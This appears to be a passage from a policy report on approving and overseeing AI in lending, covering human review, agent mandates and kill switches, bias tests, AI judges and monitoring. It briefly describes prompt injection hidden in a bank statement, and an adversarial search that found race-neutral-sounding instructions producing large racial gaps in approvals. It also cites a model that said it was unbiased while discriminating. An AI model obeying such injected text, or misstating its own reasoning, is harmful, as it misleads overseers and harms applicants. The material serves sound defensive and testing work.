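Explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and every group did worse on average than the AI alone. The people who chatted with GPT-4 gave up their correct answers most often, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations. They also understood least well which facts mattered most to the prediction. He and colleagues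 suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

The experiment casts doubt on the popular safeguard of making reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Every participant decided first, and many still abandoned correct answers. However, most participants were not lenders, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Professionals can make the opposite mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Members of the public first played the applicants. In the lending version, each borrowed 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants,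 picked one from each pair, and earned real money based on how much one of the chosen applicants had repaid.

Some of the professionals had no AI. Others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They had tended to favour women when deciding without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

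Yet they did not follow either system blindly, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than excessive trust. The sums at stake were a few euros, so bankers might take more care with real loans. Still, EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

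People trusted AI too much in one experiment and too little in the other, but in both they were poor at telling when to trust it. An officer who overruled System B at random would add new errors and remove few of the old ones.

### When do loan officers add something?

The best evidence in favour of review comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate, and a loan officer then decides. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, and found that the officers added to profit on average. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of these loans, so the officers were also willing to disagree with it.

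The officers had information that the AI lacked. Each spent about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague handling the application, and they contributed more when their notes covered details such as the family's support or the reason for a lawsuit. An officer who only rereads System B's memo does not learn such details. But giving every applicant a 30-minute meeting would take 400 hours a day, or more than 50 people, so the lender would have to save meetings for the difficult cases.

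The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show how many good customers the officers turned away. It also measures profit, and an officer can raise profit without treating applicants more fairly.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say did not lower the quality of the AI's investment advice, and customers followed the advice more. This is useful when the advice is sound, but the banker's presence may also make customers more likely to follow bad advice.

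### What improves review, and what does not

Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan evaluations, told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that showing evaluators the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation did not make them disagree with it much more often. It did help them disagree in the right cases, especially when the factors seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators refused fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

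In an earlier experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators improved when they had both the machine's explanations and a lot of information about the borrower.

These results look more favorable to explanations than those of He and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lu's evaluators worked on real loans and could use an explanation as evidence against the algorithm. The GPT-4 chat instead turned the explanations into fluent text that probably made the prediction more persuasive. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a better use of language models. An algorithm chose which parts of a model's analysis to show, and some contradicted the main AI's recommendation. People then made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately.

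System B does not come with a reliable list of the factors behind its memos. But the lender could run each high-risk file twice and highlight any fact that appears in only one memo. The officer would then have a specific discrepancy to resolve, which is easier than looking for an error that may not exist.

More information about a decision does not always help people find errors in it. In an experiment, FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot wrong data or flawed logic in credit decisions. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a list of the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge the logic. The lender should therefore test its review screen on the errors it most wants officers to catch.

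The lender could test how well its officers catch errors by slipping 100 flawed memos into their queue each month and removing them before they affect anyone's application. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. If the officers catch 70 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. Each officer would see only about ten, so the lender should not use the results to rank individuals. The planted errors should resemble System B's real mistakes, because obvious ones, such as a salary with an extra zero, would inflate the catch rate.

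Workload matters too, although incentives appear to matter more than tiredness. In the Chinese study, the officers' contribution, measured as a share of the amount lent, was 0.23 percentage points lower during the busiest hours, 0.38 points lower around public holidays, and 0.70 points lower when officers lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, which the company displayed on a large screen. After the company began giving default rates the same weight as volume in its appraisals in July 2024, officers made better use of what they learned in meetings, but fatigue and distrust of the AI had a larger negative effect than before. These are correlations at one company, but the lender could easily remove any daily target for completed memos and limit how many each officer reads.

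Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it failing to prevent harm. By that standard, if the officers kept missing most of the planted errors, the lender would stop counting their review as a safeguard and narrow what System B may do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly argues for using people where they reduce expected losses instead of keeping them as a default liability shield. That favours careful review of the riskiest memos over a glance at all of them, provided somebody also samples the rest.

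### Approving agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 JPMorgan, the largest US bank, was planning to deploy agents that could work for hours without human intervention. An agent that acts once a minute for five hours takes 300 actions, and a person who had to approve each one would save little time by using the agent.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes how the human role changes as AI does more. Mondaq numbers the five roles from 1 to 5.

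| Level | Human role | What the AI does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a bank statement |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Drafts a memo, then revises it with the officer |
| 3 | Consultant | Compares options and recommends, while the person decides | Recommends refusing a loan |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Prepares a refusal for the officer to release |
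| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors | Chases applicants for missing documents |

The levels help reveal changes that an inventory might miss. System B moved up to level 3 without anyone applying for approval when a team leader edited its prompt so that it gave verdicts on the case for lending instead of neutral summaries. Mills does not expect every use to reach level 5, and very few UK firms have agents with broad autonomy. Slaughter and May reports that the review would take the FCA's own AI for supervising firms to levels 3 and 4, but not 5.

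At level 4, a person approves each action, so the calculation about reviewers still applies. At level 5, nobody approves individual actions, so the approving authority has to approve a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, its limits and when the mandate ends. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, made a similar distinction in 2024. ABA Banking Journal quotes him as saying that the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI moves from input to co-pilot to agent, and that banks should have controls and clear accountability in place before each move.

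#### What a mandate contains

The OCC's framework mentions many of the controls an agent's mandate needs, including minimal permissions, rate limits, automatic circuit breakers and kill switches. If the lender let System B collect missing documents by itself, the mandate could read:

- Purpose: obtain missing payslips and bank statements for open applications.
- Permissions: read the applicant's file, fill in approved email templates, send them to the address on file, and order credit reports. The agent cannot reach interest rates, loan decisions or payments.
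- Spending: one credit report per application, and no more than £400 a day in total.
- Speed: at most 60 emails an hour, and two a week to any applicant.
- Human approval: any message outside the templates, and any contact with an employer.
- Stop controls: the agent loses access when it reaches a limit, and any loan officer can suspend it.
- Records: every instruction, document, tool call and result, with the time and the model version.
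- Expiry: six months after launch.

Separate software has to enforce these limits. A £400 spending limit written in the prompt isn't binding, and the agent may misread it. An applicant could also hide an instruction in a bank statement to mark the file as complete, which is known as prompt injection. Narrow permissions limit the damage, because nobody can trick an agent into approving a loan if it has no access to loan decisions.

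Spending limits let the committee calculate a worst case without understanding the model:

Largest loss = limit per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent can refund fees of up to £40, at most 50 times an hour, and nobody stops it for three hours, the firm can lose at most £6,000. The limit on the number of refunds matters as much as the limit on their size, because without it the agent could split a £400 refund into ten of £40. The formula covers only money that leaves the firm, not the harm to a customer who takes out an unaffordable loan because an agent's email misstated the interest rate.

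How easily an action can be reversed helps determine whether it still needs human review. The lender can correct a mistaken request for a payslip with an apology. It can reopen a wrongful refusal, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It may never recover a payment to a fraudster. A delay can make some actions easier to reverse. If the lender holds an agent's letters until the next morning, staff have time to withdraw a bad batch.

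The speed limit serves a similar purpose for a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can intervene. An agent that sent 300 emails in two minutes would finish before anyone had read the first. If the agent were limited to 60 emails an hour, an observer who noticed a fault within ten minutes could stop the agent after about ten emails.

Ordinary monitoring might miss the problem, because an agent can keep running normally while it does the wrong thing. After a shutdown, the lender also needs complete records to know what the agent had already done and to remedy any harm. Legal 500 reports that, in the OCC's framework, a bank may respond to a misfire by identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and independently verifying that it has put things right.

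A mandate should be narrow as well as detailed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes insuring agents only in roles with specified tasks, permissions and ways of losing money. In other cases, it recommends that insurers wait for narrower roles or explicit caps. Likewise, a committee cannot list what might go wrong with an agent whose purpose is to "help with lending". The lender's rule that a new permission counts as a new use case matters especially for agents because, as Steptoe notes, a change in an agent's authority can materially alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

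#### What US supervisors were asking in October 2026

By June 2026, US examiners were asking about "kill switches" and who had the authority to intervene, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA and based on unnamed sources. They also asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits.

By October the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking more specifically about agents, according to a later Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Besides asking about limits, approvals and shutdown, they asked whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions, what stopped agents from exceeding their authority, and whether people remained involved in key decisions. The questions, some written and some verbal, went to banks of all sizes and focused on uses such as cyber defence. The agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

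A bank with a written mandate, working limits and good records could answer most of these questions quickly. The question about human involvement would be harder, because naming the reviewers would not show whether they catch errors. The bank could use the results of its planted-error tests to show that.

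## Can testing, limits and monitoring replace explanation?

A lender can plant errors in its loan officers' queue and measure how many they catch, without knowing how the officers think. Many firms would like to approve AI systems the same way, on evidence of how the systems behave.

### The case for judging behaviour

In late 2025 the Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers. Several participants said the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. They wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can produce. In April 2026 two of the Bank's deputy governors, Breeden and Woods, reported support for changing risk management as firms deploy more complex AI, in a letter to the Chancellor.

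By June 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Consortium's workshop on generative AI was using an outcomes-based definition of explainability, which focuses on understanding decisions and on whether the system behaves as intended. Members wanted firms to test the whole system and its separate parts, because a supplier can update one part without the others. They spoke for themselves, not for their firms or the regulators.

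They argue that an approver needs to know how often a system will go wrong, how badly, and whether anyone can stop it in time. Tests, limits and monitoring provide evidence about all of this. Explanations of a language model provide much less, since the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Even for simpler models, the usual explanation tools are flawed. Slides from the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warn that tools such as SHAP assume that a model's features are unrelated to one another, which is rarely true of real data. The tools are therefore likely to mislead people about which features matter. They conclude that approval should rest on how a system behaves.

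Firms have an interest in this conclusion, because it would let them use systems that the older standard might block. There are also serious objections to it:

- Some failures are too rare for a realistic number of tests to reveal.
- Conditions change after the tests, and so does the model.
- A refused applicant wants to know why, and a low error rate is no answer.
- Testers find only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

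Testers could easily miss a problem like the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, which no test on the hospital's records would have exposed.

### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose System B, the language model that drafts the lender's credit memos, fails on a share p of files. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

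(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If System B drafts a memo for each of the lender's 200,000 applications a year, and validators spend ten minutes scoring each test, the results are:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 200,000 cases | Hours of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
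| 400 | 0.75% | 1,500 | 67 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 5,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 | 50,000 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the true number of flawed memos could be zero, but the committee cannot rule out 200 a year. If two of the 3,000 tests fail, the bound rises to 0.21%, or 420 memos a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure, because an officer can correct 200 badly worded memos, but payments to fraudsters may be impossible to recover.

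The bound holds only if the test files are a random sample of the files that System B will receive. According to the Bank of England's slides, firms often test models on clean, well-curated data and then use them in noisy or hostile conditions, so the results are too optimistic. Files from a year of low unemployment are also weak evidence of how System B would perform in a recession.

The tests must be independent too. Suppose the validators make 3,000 test files by rewriting 300 real ones in ten ways each. If System B mishandles one version, it will probably mishandle the others. Statisticians correct for this with a formula in which m is the number of files in each family and ρ is the correlation between failures within a family:

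Effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 files are equivalent to about 545 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 200 failures a year to 1,100. If no test has failed, the lender can't estimate the correlation from the results. The cautious choice is to count only the 300 original files, which raises the bound to 2,000.

The scorers must also recognise failures. If they catch only 70% of flawed memos, 3,000 tests with no detected failure are consistent with up to about 286 flawed memos a year.

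Finally, the system must stay the same. When the supplier updates the model, the lender has no clean tests of the new version. It can rerun its 3,000 files, but they are no longer a fair sample if staff have adjusted the prompt until those files passed. The lender should keep some files that nobody has used for tuning.

### Choosing the test cases

Testing on public benchmarks is a poor substitute for testing on the lender's own files. In their position paper *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience validating generative AI for financial institutions. They argue that a benchmark score should not be enough for approval, because it does not show whether a system finds the right documents, passes uncertain cases to a person or uses its tools safely. They want firms to define an unacceptable result before testing and to report the worst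 failures as well as average performance.

They also recommend testing document retrieval separately from writing. If a memo omits a second mortgage, the validators need to know whether System B received the mortgage statement. For agents, they recommend examining each action as well as the final answer, since an agent can reach a correct result after opening files it had no permission to read.

The lender needs a random sample of files to estimate the failure rate, and a separate set of difficult ones, such as joint applications, to look for weak spots. Mixing the two would invalidate the 3/n bound.

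### Paired tests and the mortgage experiment

In a paired test, validators give the system two copies of a case that differ in a single attribute. If the decisions differ consistently, the attribute must be the cause. Validators can run the test without access to the model's workings.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used this method on mortgage decisions. They first asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. They then took 1,000 real applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores.

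GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 points. An approver who relied on the model's explanation of its recommendations would have missed this disparity. A faithful explanation might have revealed it, but the model did not give one.

The experiment stated each applicant's race outright, which a lender would not normally do. In a later presentation, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) reported that the gap fell to 1.3 points when only the name suggested race. In the original experiment, adding an instruction to use no bias removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

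GPT-4 Turbo is now obsolete, and later tests of other models have given different results:

- *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five open models and found racial gaps in the interest rates they offered. The gaps were generally smaller when the application contained more financial information.
- Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own capacity, found almost no gap. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, across 1,500 pairs.
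- Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested loan decisions by seven models. Most of the effects they found were between 2 and 6 percentage points, and the gender and ethnic effects favoured women and minorities.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the model and the prompt, so the lender cannot rely on anyone else's result. The lender also needs to test many pairs. In the Gemma test, the name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 times in favour of the White name and 10 times in favour of the Black name. That result is still compatible with a gap of about 0.75 percentage points against Black applicants. For a lender with 40,000 Black applicants a year, that gap would mean 300 extra refusals a year.

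#### Fair on average, unstable for individuals

A system can treat groups almost equally and still be arbitrary. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, levels of education, places and social classes, and told the models to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

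On complaints held back for the final test, monetary awards differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed a material fact, though the instability persisted among those that passed a check. A firm that tested only for group differences would have approved these systems without learning that the wording of a complaint could change whether the customer got paid.

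Safeguards also need to be tested. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of the education and class gaps in one system. But it reversed two of the gaps in another, and did not make individual decisions more stable.

#### Biases that nobody proposed

The lender's validators would not have discovered that System B marked down darts players if they hadn't thought to change "tennis" to "darts". Arcuschin and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on luck by having a language model read sample applications and propose attributes to test. Using this method, they found that some models favoured formally written loan applications, and they checked whether the models' written reasoning gave the attribute as a reason.

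To measure how much the method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted hidden biases in a model, and the method found 85% of them. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot detect a bias that neither the language model nor a person proposes, so the true share of missed biases could be higher than 15%.

### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers try to make a system fail. They might hide instructions in a bank statement, submit contradictory payslips or search for a prompt that causes discrimination.

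After finding that Gemma approved Black and White applicants at almost equal rates, Tripathy and Buckmann told a second model to look for instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants without much changing those for White applicants. In the worst case it found, the lending model approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. The instruction told the model to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including their names, resembled that of successful past borrowers, but it did not mention race. A careless team leader could write something similar without meaning harm.

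They ran the search four times, and the gaps it produced ranged from 1.8 to 27.6 points. A tester who ran only the least successful search would have thought the model fairly safe. Adversarial testing is good at proving that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is poor evidence that there are none. The 3/n formula does not apply to its results, because the testers do not choose cases at random.

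The study also contains the best argument against judging a model by its outputs alone. Gemma's decisions were almost equal across races, but its internal activity still distinguished applicants by race. When the researchers strengthened that signal, they could turn almost all of 32 approvals for White applicants into refusals. The model had apparently learned to suppress the signal rather than remove it.

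This should worry an approver, though nobody at the lender will strengthen signals inside System B by accident. The practical risk is that a new prompt brings the bias back, which the lender can guard against by repeating its paired tests after every prompt change. Looking inside the model would not have fully solved the problem either. Tripathy and Buckmann tried a standard tool for finding individual concepts in a model, and it did not find race.

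### A second model as judge

People take ten minutes to score each memo, so they cannot score many tests. A second language model can score thousands in an hour, and the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.80, and the models that judged most like people had values between 0.78 and 0.82.

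The accuracy of AI judges varies a lot between tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. The models were 91% to 93% accurate on one set of examples but averaged only 71% on another, which concerned safety. The lender therefore has to measure a judge's accuracy on credit memos.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the good answers but passed only about 3% of the bad ones. That balance is useful for a safety check, but a judge with those error rates reversed could have the same overall accuracy and be dangerous.

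Using several AI judges is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Ten smaller judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as another model in 73 of the 84 cases where that model was confidently wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found items on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer.

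In tests by Hossain and colleagues, choosing judges from different suppliers helped little. Combining leading models with smaller open ones helped more, because their errors overlapped less.

#### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of memos that a judge flags is not the share that are flawed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for adjusting a limit on failures to allow for this:

Expected share flagged = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true failure rate

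Suppose the judge detects 90% of flawed memos and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 2% of System B's memos omit an important fact, which is the board's limit, the judge will flag:

0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.02 = 6.7%

If the lender took the 6.7% at face value, it would think System B was failing at more than three times the limit. The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate is 4% instead of 5%, the 6.7% implies that 3.1% of memos are flawed, well above the limit. A judge is therefore a poor way to measure rare failures unless people have scored a large sample to establish its error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that mistakes by the people scoring also carry over into the correction.

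The lender can still use the judge to choose which memos people read. Out of 200,000 memos, it would flag 13,400, including 3,600 of the 4,000 flawed ones. At ten minutes each, reading the flagged memos would take about 2,200 hours a year. Staff should also read a random sample of the others, because the 400 flawed memos that the judge passed may have something in common.

### Filters and permissions

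An output filter checks each result and blocks those that break a rule. Simple rules work well for faults a program can easily recognise, such as an interest rate that is not on the lender's price list. A filter for subtler faults produces many false alarms when the faults are rare. Suppose a lender produces 200,000 memos a year and one in 1,000 is unacceptable. A filter that catches 95% of the bad memos and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 190 bad memos and about 2,000 good ones. Staff who find that nine out of ten blocked memos are fine may start releasing them without reading them. Filters also miss harmful content in innocent-sounding language. For example, a filter that searched for racial terms would not have caught the instruction about successful past borrowers.

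Narrow permissions, such as those in an agent's mandate, work without anyone having to recognise a bad output. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate what a language model suggests from what other software actually does. Such controls are the most dependable substitutes for explanation because a committee can check them line by line. But they cannot prevent harmful actions that the permissions allow. For example, System B could leave a second mortgage out of a memo without any special permissions.

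### Monitoring and automatic suspension

Tests before launch cannot cover conditions that arise later, so the lender has to keep measuring. Suppose staff score 40 random memos a day, which takes nearly seven hours, and software suspends System B if four or more omit an important fact. If the true omission rate is 2%, the software will suspend System B by chance on about one day in 120, or twice a year. If an unannounced update raises the rate to 6%, as happened in September, the suspension will come after about five working days on average. The lender's quarterly sample took more than five weeks to reach the owner.

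In five days, System B would still draft about 3,700 memos, of which some 220 would be flawed. A model judge can provide a faster warning. It would normally flag about 54 of each day's 800 memos. If the failure rate rose to 6%, it would flag about 81 on the first day, which is far outside the usual variation. A judge can therefore be good at detecting change even if its error rates are uncertain, as long as nobody updates the judge at the same time.

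Monitoring is poor at detecting very rare failures. If a fault rose from one memo in 1,000 to three, the daily samples would contain about 30 cases a year instead of ten, and the lender might need months to be sure of the increase. The Bank of England's slides warn that checks every six months may be too infrequent for models that keep adjusting themselves, and that performance can fall too abruptly for a firm to fix the model in time. They suggest having an approved fallback model ready.

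Suspending an AI system can also cause harm if there is no fallback. In February 2026, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off a faulty system but also delays payments across the financial system. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. That would require some of the analysis of inner workings that firms at the roundtables wanted to move away from.

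### Which uses can a committee approve?

Testing, limits and monitoring support some approvals much better than others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept less explanation for internal tools, such as staff chatbots, than for systems that affect customers, according to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law. A committee should also ask how much harm one failure could do and whether the lender could reverse it.

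| Use | What the committee needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| System B summarises files with citations | Clean tests on real files, paired tests, daily samples | Behavioural evidence is enough |
| An agent asks applicants for missing payslips | Narrow permissions, rate limits, automatic suspension | Behavioural evidence is enough |
| A model pauses payments that look fraudulent | Measured error rates, and staff who can quickly release a payment | Behavioural evidence is enough |
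| A system refuses loans or insurance claims | The same evidence, and a faithful reason for each refusal | The firm still owes reasons |
| A system decides compensation for complaints | The same evidence, stability tests, and a reason the customer can challenge | The firm still owes reasons |
| An agent can send payments of any size | A limit on the possible loss, which is missing | Refuse |
| A language model refuses loans alone, and its supplier changes it without notice | Reasons and a stable version, both missing | Refuse |

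Testing cannot replace explanation for loan refusals in the US, because the law requires lenders to give accurate reasons however well their systems perform. More generally, a test on 3,000 files can show that a system is usually right, but a particular applicant may be one of the exceptions. Without a reason, that person cannot point out, for example, that the lender used the wrong income figure. For insurance, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that explanations are especially important for decisions on claims.

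The lender can often split a use of AI into parts so that each has the evidence it needs. System B could extract income and debts from the documents, and validators could check its output against the originals. An interpretable version of System A, the lender's credit score, could then make the decision and supply the reasons. The applicant would get an accurate explanation of the decision even though nobody could explain how System B reads a payslip.

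People who insist on explanations and people who trust tests should both refuse to approve the agent if its payments are unlimited. Nobody can explain its choices, and even 30,000 tests without an error could not rule out one bad payment in 10,000, which could be of any size. The committee might reasonably approve the agent if the size and number of its payments were capped.
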